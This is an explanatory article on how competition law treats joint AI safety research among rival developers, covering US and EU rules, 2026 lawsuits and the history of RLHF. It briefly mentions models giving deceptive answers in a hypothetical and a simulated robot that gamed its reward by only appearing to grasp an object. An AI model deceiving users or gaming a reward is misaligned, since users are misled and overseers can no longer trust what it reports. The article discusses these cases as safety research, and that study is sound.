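# Joint AI Safety Research Among Rivals and the Boundary With Capabilities Collaboration

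## The question and its background

In joint AI safety research among rivals, competing AI companies work together to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. They may test one another's models, report incidents to one another or build shared tools for finding dangerous behaviour. The companies still compete to sell AI systems, and courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful or more capable, so a joint safety project can turn into cooperation on the products over which the firms compete. Lawyers and researchers who plan such a project have to decide where safety research ends, how to keep the project inside that limit, and whether anyone can draw the limit clearly.

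The question mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models they had already released to the public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. The companies disagree about how serious the regulatory risk is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in September 2026 for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A few days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver,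 as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects reactions from current and former US enforcers, who have mostly doubted that the industry needs a special exemption.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum as an industry non-profit for the safe development of frontier AI, whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. Its members also exchange information under a voluntary arrangement, but few details of that arrangement are public.

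### How training works, and why safety and capabilities overlap

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which are set by a process called training.

In initial training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm computes a penalty, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. A model that predicts text well has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and computer code.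 It is still a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as lists of questions in its training text often do.

Post-training then turns the model into a product. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on human judgements about which of two answers is better (the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that has to pass a test. The developer uses largely the same algorithms to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and admit uncertainty as to teach it to follow instructions and finish long tasks.

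Capabilities are what a model can do, and how well, across tasks that users or developers value. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Because safety research is defined by its purpose, the same work can be safety research and also improve capabilities. For example, researchers might train a model to stop stating falsehoods in order to prevent harm, and also make it more accurate, which customers will pay for. Such a method is a dual-use technique, and the resulting gain in capabilities is its capabilities spillover. The amount of spillover varies widely between methods. A filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions probably adds little to what a model can do for ordinary users, whereas a better way of learning from human judgements could improve almost every answer.

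### The basic law

The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Violating it is a felony. FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1* lists fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for anyone else, with up to ten years in prison for individuals.

Taken literally, the words would cover almost any business contract, but the Supreme Court long ago limited them to unreasonable restraints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, gives the example of two people who form a partnership. Their agreement restrains trade in some sense, yet it may well be reasonable and therefore lawful.

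Courts treat some types of agreement as illegal per se, condemning them without examining their effects because they are so harmful to competition. These include plain arrangements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, and defendants may not offer a justification for them. Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. This is the presumptive test, according to the International Antitrust Cartel Handbook's *Section 1 of the Sherman Act and the Per Se Rule*. The Supreme Court set out the order of proof in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a relevant market. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition that justifies the restraint. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing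 that the defendants could reasonably have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means.

Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not breach it, even if the delay hurts customers. The distinction between unilateral action and agreement can be fine, as a clause in OpenAI's charter shows. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead observes that a promise only to stop competing might count as unilateral. Assisting the rival, though, presumably requires its consent, which would create an agreement.

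An agreement does not need a signed document either. In July 2026 the federal Third Circuit appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into the same pricing software, each knowing that its competitors did too. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts this with the Ninth Circuit's August 2025 decision to uphold the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas casino operators, though the allegations differed. Although both cases concern room prices and a safety tool recommends no prices, they matter to AI firms that plan to run common software on pooled data, because a court may treat the shared system as part of the evidence of an agreement.

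Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU counterpart of section 1, as Hua and Belfield explain in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). It prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement whose benefits outweigh the restriction, provided that consumers receive a fair share of those benefits, the restriction is indispensable and real competition remains. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rule applies to any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, including American developers.

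Firms compete on quality and on how soon they release new products, as well as on price, so an agreement can harm competition without changing any prices. If three developers merge their research programmes, buyers may lose a better product that a separate programme would have found. Firms can also compete on safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, which can suffer severe commercial damage when they fall short of public expectations. Firms that agree to meet a common safety level and never exceed it therefore restrict competition, even though their agreement concerns safety.

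### Leaving "safety" and breaking the law are different things

Joint research on AI capabilities is not unlawful in itself, although readers new to the subject often assume that the law permits joint safety research and forbids joint capabilities research. Under a US statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a contract to carry out a joint research venture "shall not be deemed illegal per se". The text in govinfo's *Rule of reason standard* requires courts to judge such a venture by its reasonableness, including its effects on competition in research and development. Felstead notes that the definition of a joint venture is broad enough to cover theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The Act also limits damages to the actual loss, whereas antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim three times that amount. These rules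 apply whether or not the research is about safety.

When a joint safety project begins to improve the participants' models, it has gone beyond the purpose the firms gave for it. This does not in itself break the law, but the firms' lawyers have to reassess how the cooperation affects competition and what justifies it.

Rivals that collaborate only on safety can still harm competition. Engineers at a meeting about red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults, might tell one another when their next models will come out. Release dates are competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts that help rivals predict or match one another. The firms might also agree not to develop better safety tools on their own, or refuse a smaller competitor access to a tool it needs to win customers.

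The boundary still matters. Under the rule of reason, firms would justify a joint safety project by arguing that it reduces harm, and that argument weakens if most of the work has become general product improvement. Legal protection may also cover only safety work. For example, a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would exempt only information-sharing on listed threats. The boundary also matters to people who fear that developers are already moving too fast, because they have little to gain from a safety project that speeds up all of its members.

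### Joint advance and joint restraint

A safety project can become coordination on capabilities in two opposite ways. In a joint advance, rivals improve their models together, on purpose or through spillover. In a joint restraint, they agree to hold capabilities back, for instance by delaying a release or not pursuing a line of research.

Joint advance tends to be easier to defend in law, because research that yields better products is a benefit that competition law exists to protect. The risks are the loss of independent effort and what the firms learn about one another along the way. Joint restraint is harder to defend. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer would notify its competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would pause until someone had dealt with the risk. He thinks that such a pause "could be the most practical and useful safety intervention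 available", but that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output, one of the classic targets of the Sherman Act. He adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act excludes agreements that restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight reaches a similar view in *AI Pacing Agreements*, that plaintiffs can characterise a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutes protect it only in part. Competition lawyers therefore often find it easiest to defend the kind of coordination that worries safety advocates most.

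On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of the other companies had publicly agreed with him the same day. In the pending case, the subscribers allege that this was an unlawful agreement and that slower progress reduces the value of what they pay for. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public approval of an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed commitment would be.

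The deeper dispute is whether a company can slow down alone. The complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs see the statement as coordination taking shape, but a safety advocate could cite it as proof that individual restraint will fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate that the business lobby published in November, still contained disagreement over whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

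### Firms A, B and C

In a hypothetical example, firms A, B and C are frontier developers that sell competing AI assistants. Each has found that its model sometimes gives deceptive answers, which leave the user with a false belief even though the model's internal computations contain the correct information. The firms plan to build a shared detector, a program that examines a model while it answers and scores how likely the answer is to be deceptive. Each firm will continue to train and sell its own models.

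The plan has two parts, a shared interpretability tool and a pool of 50,000 red-team conversations. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. The three models differ internally, so the firms need software that presents those computations in a comparable form. In the red-team conversations, testers tried to make a model mislead them. The conversations have preference labels, which record the answer a human reviewer preferred when the model offered more than one.

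Everything in the plan has both a safety use and other uses. Firm A could feed the detector's score back into post-training to make its model more accurate on every subject. Firm B could use the preference labels to make its assistant more pleasant to talk to, and firm C's engineers might learn from the interpretability tool why their model fails at long calculations. If the firms pursued these gains together, they would be advancing capabilities jointly.

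The same detector could lead to joint restraint. Suppose the three firms agree not to release any model that gives deceptive answers in more than 2% of test conversations. This agreement sets a safety standard, and it also commits each firm to delay a model that fails. If a customer sued and the court applied the rule of reason, the customer would try to show that the delays harmed buyers, and the firms would answer that fewer users were deceived. The customer might then reply that each firm could have published its own score and let buyers choose.

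## What competition enforcers treat as crossing the line

The 2% release rule is the riskiest thing firms A, B and C could add to their detector project, because all three would then hold back products together. An enforcer would worry much less about shared software for reading the models' internal computations. Several other things rivals do in the name of safety fall between these two, and the legal risk of each depends mostly on how free every firm remains to decide what it builds and when it sells it.

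### From threat reports to a joint slowdown

The list below ranks the main kinds of conduct from lowest to highest legal risk under US law. The order is a judgement, and the facts of a particular project can move a kind of conduct up or down.

| Conduct | Likely US test | Harm an enforcer would allege |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat indicators | Rule of reason, with little harm to weigh | Firms pass on commercial plans along with the warnings |
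| Testing one another's models | Rule of reason | Firms learn how strong a rival's next model is and relax their own efforts |
| Developing a method together | Rule of reason, by statute for research ventures | Fewer independent research efforts |
| Exchanging training plans and release dates | Rule of reason for the exchange; per se if it serves a plain agreement to limit output | Firms match their rivals instead of trying to beat them |
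| Agreeing to use one method | Rule of reason, sometimes in a shortened form | No firm offers buyers a better method |
| Agreeing to slow down | Possibly per se | Customers get fewer products, or get them later |

A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack or a weakness, such as the wording of a prompt that led firm A's model to mislead its user. Mondaq compares sharing these indicators to exchanging cybersecurity warnings, which US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Firms B and C can use the wording to check their own models without learning about A's prices or plans, unless A's engineers mention them.

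Joint testing carries more risk when the models are unreleased. Suppose B lets A test its next assistant for deception, and A's testers notice that it is barely better than the current one. A might then cancel an expensive training run it had planned to keep up with B. Both firms' customers would lose, even though the firms discussed only deception.

When rivals develop a method together, the usual complaint is that they have replaced several attempts with one. If three firms were each pursuing a different idea for research on deception in AI models, a merged project might drop the idea that would have worked best. An enforcer would therefore ask how many other developers are working on the problem and whether the three firms remain free to continue on their own.

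Exchanging training plans and release dates is harder to justify, because the firms can build a detector without them. Suppose A learns that neither rival will release a new model before June. It can then cut its spending and release in May without losing customers, whereas it would have hurried if it had feared a March launch. Enforcers already treat sharing such information as a problem in itself. In September 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with the property manager Pinnacle that, according to Legal 500, would stop the company from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data and from sharing such data with competitors.

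A, B and C could build the detector together and still leave each firm free to use something else, but promising to use only the joint detector goes further, because no firm then has a reason to find a better one. When the harm from such a promise is obvious, courts sometimes apply a shortened rule-of-reason analysis called a quick look. An open standard that firms may adopt or ignore carries much less antitrust risk, and probably less than swapping release dates. One of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with AI safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures.

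An agreement to slow down could fall under the per se rule. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits between competitors under that rule. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because college teams have to agree on some rules to play one another. AI developers do not need a rival's consent to sell a model, so they would find it hard to rely on the same exception.

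The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that companies pause together after a failed safety test, and Felstead compares versions of this scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal concern. If the companies sign a commitment to stop, they risk per se treatment. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

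He also identifies a dilemma in designing a pause. Companies will trust a pause only if it has commitments, notices, checks and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove the agreement and its terms. Firms A, B and C could avoid the problem by each announcing its own limit on deceptive answers, with no promise to the others, but then none could be sure that a rival would keep to its limit when a large customer was waiting for the product.

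### Why safety does not excuse a restraint

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade competitive bidding, so clients could not compare prices when choosing an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and be "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare".

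The Court held that Congress had chosen competition as the general policy in the Sherman Act and that judges could not reconsider that choice for one industry, so it did not consider whether low bids led to unsafe buildings. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. Under the rule of reason, defendants may therefore argue that their agreement helps competition, or harms it less than the plaintiff claims, but not that competition itself is dangerous.

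Firms A, B and C could make two arguments in court. They could claim that pooling their red-team conversations let them build a detector that none could have built alone, and that each now sells a more truthful assistant. A court can weigh this, because a better product is a competitive benefit. They could also claim that without the 2% rule, the race to release would have led each firm to sell deceptive models. This is essentially the engineers' argument, and it would probably fail even if it were true.

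The decision gives companies a reason to describe their safety work as product improvement, which makes the boundary with capabilities work harder to see. The more convincingly A, B and C show that customers get a better assistant, the stronger their legal defence becomes, but the harder it is for them to maintain that the project is only about safety.

The Court's 1978 decision concerned a ban on a form of competition, so it does not prevent rivals from doing research together or publishing test results that help buyers choose. It also left open how far safety counts as product quality when the people at risk are not customers. Customers have a reason to pay for a deception detector because it protects them when they use the assistant, but they may not value a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons at all, because it protects strangers. Firms would find it harder to argue that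 the filter improves product quality, although it may prevent far more harm.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards pauses that follow from monitored tests, since the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Judges would have to distinguish AI from other dangerous products, and the Court's language about dangerous goods leaves them little room to do so. One contributor to the Chamber's debate reads the case as arguably preventing courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and fears that if safety could justify a restraint, companies would ask for the same treatment for many other social aims.

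Congress can make the choice that the Court refused to make. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop work when a model crossed a stated threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would not impose such a requirement.

### What officials and companies said in 2026

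Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in his essay of 12 September. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate talks between the developers "or at least enable" them, though it would not have to take part.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would welcome federal safety requirements. He added that "we do not believe we need to wait" for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting the work. His position is compatible with Amodei's if they have different work in mind. Companies can test one another's released models without a waiver, but agreeing on a slower schedule would be much riskier.

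Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, as Mondaq reports. In business, a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. Ferguson is concerned that large developers could help write rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow, and then use the exemption to avoid competing among themselves.

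The companies may also have asked for more than Amodei's essay did. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That goes beyond a waiver for certain conversations and helps explain why officials responded as though the industry wanted permission to limit output.

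Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, who was then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and said that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Companies can use this offer to ask about a specific plan, but it does not commit the department to approving one.

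Two former officials who took a more critical position reached a similar conclusion. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division before 2025, said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. He thought genuine collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same period, wrote that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

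Even if all four officials are right that safety research needs no exemption, that does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development. Mondaq draws the line between safety research and such agreements where companies discuss release timing, training investment or the speed of innovation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

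Reassurance from federal officials also has limited value in court. An agency's statement governs only its own enforcement discretion, although judges may find it persuasive. Customers can still sue, and so can state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement policy does not bind.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Customers sued three days after Ferguson's remark became public. The four subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege an unlawful slowdown agreement and ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

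The plaintiffs rely on press reports and named executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' approving replies were the acceptance, and OpenAI's later statement about its joint safety work was the confirmation.

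The plaintiffs also cite the companies' request for a waiver as evidence. They point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency required the companies to act. They argue that the companies showed they understood the legal risk by asking for permission, and showed intent by going ahead without it. Stan calls this sequence central to the case.

Defendants could argue that the plaintiffs have not met the standard set by *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which requires them to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Similar behaviour by rivals is not enough by itself. An executive who praises an essay may agree with it without promising to change any release date. OpenAI's statement about joint work does not make an agreement plausible either, if the work was safety research that left each company's release schedule unchanged. The evidence would be much stronger if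 the plaintiffs could show that a company had delayed a model on condition that another did the same.

The waiver argument poses another problem for the plaintiffs. Huamani reports that they accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, and even for an antitrust exemption. They therefore have to argue that a lawful request can still show what the companies thought about their other conduct. If courts readily accepted this, lawyers would hesitate to ask an agency any question in writing.

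The AI subscribers must also prove that the alleged slowdown injured them. In a case about Google's default search agreements, a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that the agreements had held back innovation. According to Legal 500, the consumers had offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers will probably have to show which improvements they would have received sooner, and that the agreement caused the delay rather than a technical problem or a company's own caution.

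The plaintiffs recognise that AI development needs to slow for safety's sake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but they object that Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". A company that delays its own model because the model failed a test is doing what they say they want. CBS News quotes their view that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

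Much of the dispute in the autumn was about which court or tribunal would hear the claims. SpaceXAI asked to be separated from the other defendants and to have the claims against it go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The plaintiffs opposed both requests on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused the request for separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Such a ruling does not decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether an agreement to slow down would be lawful.

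The companies also face a lawsuit that seeks the opposite result. In November, four nonprofit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They allege that the companies broke the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health. A court-ordered halt would presumably not be the kind of agreement that the subscribers complain about, because each company would be obeying the court.

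### The missing US guidance

The FTC and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, before the present dispute began. Under the guidelines, the agencies would not ordinarily challenge a research venture for its effect on innovation if at least three other comparable, independent research efforts remained. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, with a deadline of 24 April. The FTC invited views on information and data sharing, among other subjects, and Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had left businesses "in the dark". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July.

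According to Felstead, several commenters asked for protection for safety collaboration between AI developers. He wants the agencies to state when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. Most experts in the Chamber's November debate opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance.

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance on how federal prosecutors should assess the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance came from a task force that Woodward helps to lead. Firms A, B and C might learn from it how prosecutors would judge their internal controls, but they would still have to work out for themselves what agreements they may make with one another.

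### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law is more explicit about slowing technology down. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment. Authorities may treat a plain agreement of this type as a restriction "by object", which means they need not prove its actual effects. The companies may still try to justify it under the exemption in Article 101(3), whereas a US defendant cannot justify such an agreement once a court applies the per se rule. The European Commission applied these principles to technology that reduces harm in its 2021 decision on car emissions.

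A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research and development agreements, provided that competitors' combined share of the relevant market is at most 25% when they make the agreement. The parties must meet conditions such as giving access to the results, and they lose the exemption if they bar one another from independent research in unrelated fields. Three leading developers could easily exceed 25%, depending on how an authority defined the market. They would then have to assess the detector project individually under Article 101(3) and show that its benefits outweighed the harm.

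The UK applies a similar prohibition under the Competition Act 1998 and has its own block exemption for research, also with a 25% limit for competitors. Developers that sell in both markets have to check both sets of rules, because an exemption from the EU rules does not protect them in the UK.

Firms can break European competition law without signing an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Commission's competition department, discussing pricing algorithms in March 2026, emphasised that authorities need not prove a formal agreement. Evidence of concerted practices or an exchange of information is enough. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into suspected information-sharing by hotel chains through a common data provider. A shared server holding unreleased test results from A, B and C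 would raise a comparable question.

European authorities have been somewhat more willing to count benefits to society. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors let companies count collective environmental benefits if the people who gain substantially include the customers affected by the agreement. The UK authority's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements goes further and lets companies count climate benefits to all UK consumers. Neither policy was written for AI safety. A developer could argue by analogy that fewer AI-assisted attacks benefit everyone, but it would still have to show that the restriction was indispensable and that enough competition remained.

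## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Lawyers can apply these rules to a joint project only if they know how its techniques affect the participants' products. RLHF is the best-documented case of a safety method becoming part of commercial AI, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form together.

### From human judgements to a trained model

Developers use RLHF to teach qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This supervised training produced the starting point for RLHF.

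The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

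P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3. The gap is 1.0, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared the formula to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A reward gap of 1.0 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

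The researchers fitted the reward model with the same −ln(p) penalty as in initial training, except that p is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The trained model's predictions cannot be perfect, because people disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted about 70% of the choices of contractors whose labels were not used in training.

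In the last stage the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Without a limit, the language model would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The algorithm therefore maximises the reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting point:

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y given x) / ρ(y given x)]

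In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, and ρ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer's reward is 1.0 and the model has become 50 times more likely to give it. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.39 and the net reward is still positive. With β at 0.3 the penalty is 1.17, which exceeds the reward, so the algorithm pushes the model back toward the starting model.

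*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty for diverging from the original model: it keeps the model's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. In early experiments, models exploited weak judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

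The same program can train a model to be harmless, flattering or good at sales, depending on the instructions to the labellers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accidental demonstration of this. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for straying from the original model. The researchers had told the labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write fluent text of exactly that kind.

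### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained software on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to the large neural networks then learning to play video games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. In the Atari games and robot tasks, the researchers needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

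Both employers called this safety work. On DeepMind's website, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented it as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. OpenAI credited both organisations' safety teams and said that they planned to continue working together. They reasoned that a person who writes a goal by hand may get it slightly wrong, and that a system pursuing the wrong goal can be dangerous. The paper also gave a capabilities reason, which was that the method could extend reinforcement learning to the many tasks for which nobody can write a suitable reward.

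In 2019, OpenAI extended the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model could continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. For summarisation, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons and mostly learned to copy sentences. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. OpenAI said it wanted to bring safety techniques closer to conversation between machines and people, but it also said that the work mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective".

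In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues showed that better human feedback could improve a model's summaries. They collected comparisons in large batches and monitored how well the labellers agreed with the researchers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Length accounted for part of the improvement, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. The researchers said they were motivated partly by longer-term concern about misalignment, meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. They argued that an invented fact in a summary is easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous.

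Two years later OpenAI applied RLHF to its customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues, most of whom belonged to the company's alignment team, trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Firms A, B and C's pool of 50,000 labelled conversations is similar in scale, although most developers now have far more data. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The largest reinforcement-learning run took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's initial training. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.

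The safety results were more mixed. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked for toxic text. The researchers had told the labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and they considered the model's obedience to harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the new model was slightly less toxic than its predecessor and no less biased.

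OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credited the company's alignment research for the improvement. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with the same methods and small changes to the data collection. Within about five years, a project by the safety teams of two developers had become part of a product that one of them used to compete with Google, the other's parent company.

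Whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 depends on the measure. It scored lower on several academic tests of reading and translation. The researchers called such a loss an "alignment tax", a drop in performance that might lead developers to avoid a safety method. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning. Under an agreement that measured capabilities by those tests, InstructGPT would have counted as slightly less capable than GPT-3, even though the researchers reported that it improved the model for customers more than a hundredfold increase in size would have.

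### Later methods

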